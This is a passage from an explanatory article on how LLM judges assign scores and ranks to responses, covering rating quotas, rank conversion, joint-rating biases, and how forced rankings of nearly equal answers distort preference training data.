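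The judge can do better if the prompt describes the whole group. On the typing task, GPT-5-mini's prompt included the average for all workers (42.5% correct) and the standard deviation (15.5 points). On the quintile scale, scores 1 to 5 made up 22.3%, 17.3%, 15.8%, 22.3% and 22.3% of its ratings, close to the target although it rated each worker separately.

The average and standard deviation are enough to turn the quota into fixed cut-offs. If performance follows a bell curve, a fifth of the workers fall below 42.5 − 0.84 × 15.5, or about 29.5%, and the other cut-offs are about 38.6%, 46.4% and 55.5%. The model's ratings in the bonus experiment imply an estimated overall performance of about 36% for a worker who typed three of ten images correctly. That is between the two lowest cut-offs, so the worker should get a 2.

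Matching the shares doesn't prove that the model put the right workers in each fifth. One page of ten images is a noisy sample of a worker's performance, and Rilke and Sliwka measured accuracy on this task only for ratings from 0 to 100.

This method is harder to use with chatbot responses. Everyone understands a share of correctly typed images in the same way, but a judge learns little from an average helpfulness of 3.7 without knowing what kind of response received that score. The cut-offs also have to come from the group being rated. If developers took them from last year's responses and the new ones were much better, far more than a fifth would fall in the top category.

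### Converting scores to ranks

Developers can collect separate scores and sort them afterwards instead of asking the judge to follow a quota, such as using each score once across five responses. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes this method, among others.

| Response | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's separate score | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Rank | 1 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 5 |
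| Score under the quota | 5 | ? | ? | ? | 1 |

B, C and D must be given a 4, a 3 and a 2, but their separate scores are tied and don't show which response should get which. There are six possible orders, so a random choice has a one-in-six chance of being right if the responses really differ. The five responses form ten pairs, of which seven had a winner before the conversion and three were tied. Sorting the scores gives no grounds for picking a winner in the tied pairs.

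Ranking removes differences in severity, and it removes compression unless the compression has produced ties, but it also discards the size of the gaps between scores. The ranks no longer show that E scored two points below its nearest rival, while A scored only one point above its own.

### Rating responses together

Joint rating can separate B, C and D because the judge processes them side by side and may detect a difference that it missed when scoring them separately. It also takes fewer calls. *RewardAnything* (2025), which presents a reward model that scores and ranks all the responses to a prompt at once, points out that comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 comparisons. Scoring them separately takes ten calls, and scoring them together takes one, though with a much longer prompt.

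The main disadvantage of rating several responses together is that the other items in the prompt can influence each rating. *Judged in Company* (2026) examines this effect and describes several earlier examples. GPT-4 labelled speech as violent less often when it had more items to label at once. In search tasks, changing the order or selection of documents in a prompt affected which ones a model labelled as relevant. People also judge items relative to the range they have seen.

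Such effects do most harm when a pipeline compares scores from different prompts. A response that deserves a 3 might get a 4 beside weak responses and a 2 beside strong ones. A worse response rated in a weak group could then outscore a better one rated in a strong group. Pipelines should use joint scores to compare responses only within the same prompt, unless they can link the groups.

The order of responses within a prompt can affect their ratings. *Judged in Company* describes BatchPrompt, which repeats the task with the items in different orders and takes a vote. This reduces the influence of position but loses some of the efficiency of batching.

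Software can also create false differences. When *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) scores two responses in one prompt, it records a 1 for any response without a valid score, so a formatting failure can make a good response lose. When it asks directly which response is better, the same kind of failure is only recorded as a tie.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to isolate the effect of rating several model responses together. *EvoRS* (2026) states that ordering responses at once can help a judge distinguish between answers to the same prompt, but it describes this as a potential benefit and not as the result of a controlled comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of batching, in which the judge assessed one response on several criteria at once. This made the judges less accurate in seven of eight set-ups and made the smaller judge,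 Qwen2.5 3B, more likely to say a response met a criterion. The effect on GPT-OSS-20B was much smaller.

Rilke and Sliwka's job applications are the closest to a direct test, because a model wrote them all from similar instructions. However, their quality varied widely by design. Four answers from one strong model may be much more alike, so a side-by-side comparison would reveal fewer differences and position or style could more easily decide the order.

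### Four nearly equal answers

The risk for preference data is greatest when a pipeline forces similar answers into different ranks. In the invented example below, the judge has to give each of the four answers to a prompt a different score from 1 to 4.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt X, true quality | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt Y, true quality | 4.02 | 4.01 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
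| Scores if the judge ranks both prompts correctly | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The scores are identical for both prompts, and each prompt yields six pairs with a clear winner. The winners reflect large differences for prompt X, but for prompt Y they would mean almost nothing even if they were all correct, which is unlikely. If the judge's impression of each answer contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the judge will rank the best answer to prompt Y above the worst only 53% of the time. On average, 3.1 of the six labels for prompt Y will be correct, compared with 3 by chance, while nearly all six will be correct for prompt X.

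Direct preference optimization would treat a pair from prompt Y as a win like any other. A training formula that uses the size of the gap, like the one for UltraFeedback's reward model, could do more harm if developers used it with these scores, because it would push the model to separate the best and worst answers by three points for both prompts, although the true gaps are 4 and 0.03.

Allowing ties would avoid most of this. Developers could also repeat the joint rating with the answers in different orders and keep only the pairs whose winner never changes. If two answers are equally good and only random error separates them, the same one will win four independent runs one time in eight. But this filter would not remove a consistent preference for one answer's style.

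A quota over the whole dataset would be less harmful than a quota for each prompt, since four similar answers to one prompt could all receive the same score. Mead and Sibbing made a comparable change in a simulation, where they fired the lowest-rated people in the whole firm instead of the lowest in each workgroup. The workforce improved slightly more than in earlier research, but they changed other parts of the simulation too.

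When used for preference labels, a dataset-wide quota has a different weakness, which is that it can leave many answers to the same prompt tied. Quality can vary much more between prompts than among the answers to one prompt, as in Landesberg's data. A quota over such a dataset would mostly separate prompts that get good answers from prompts that get poor ones.
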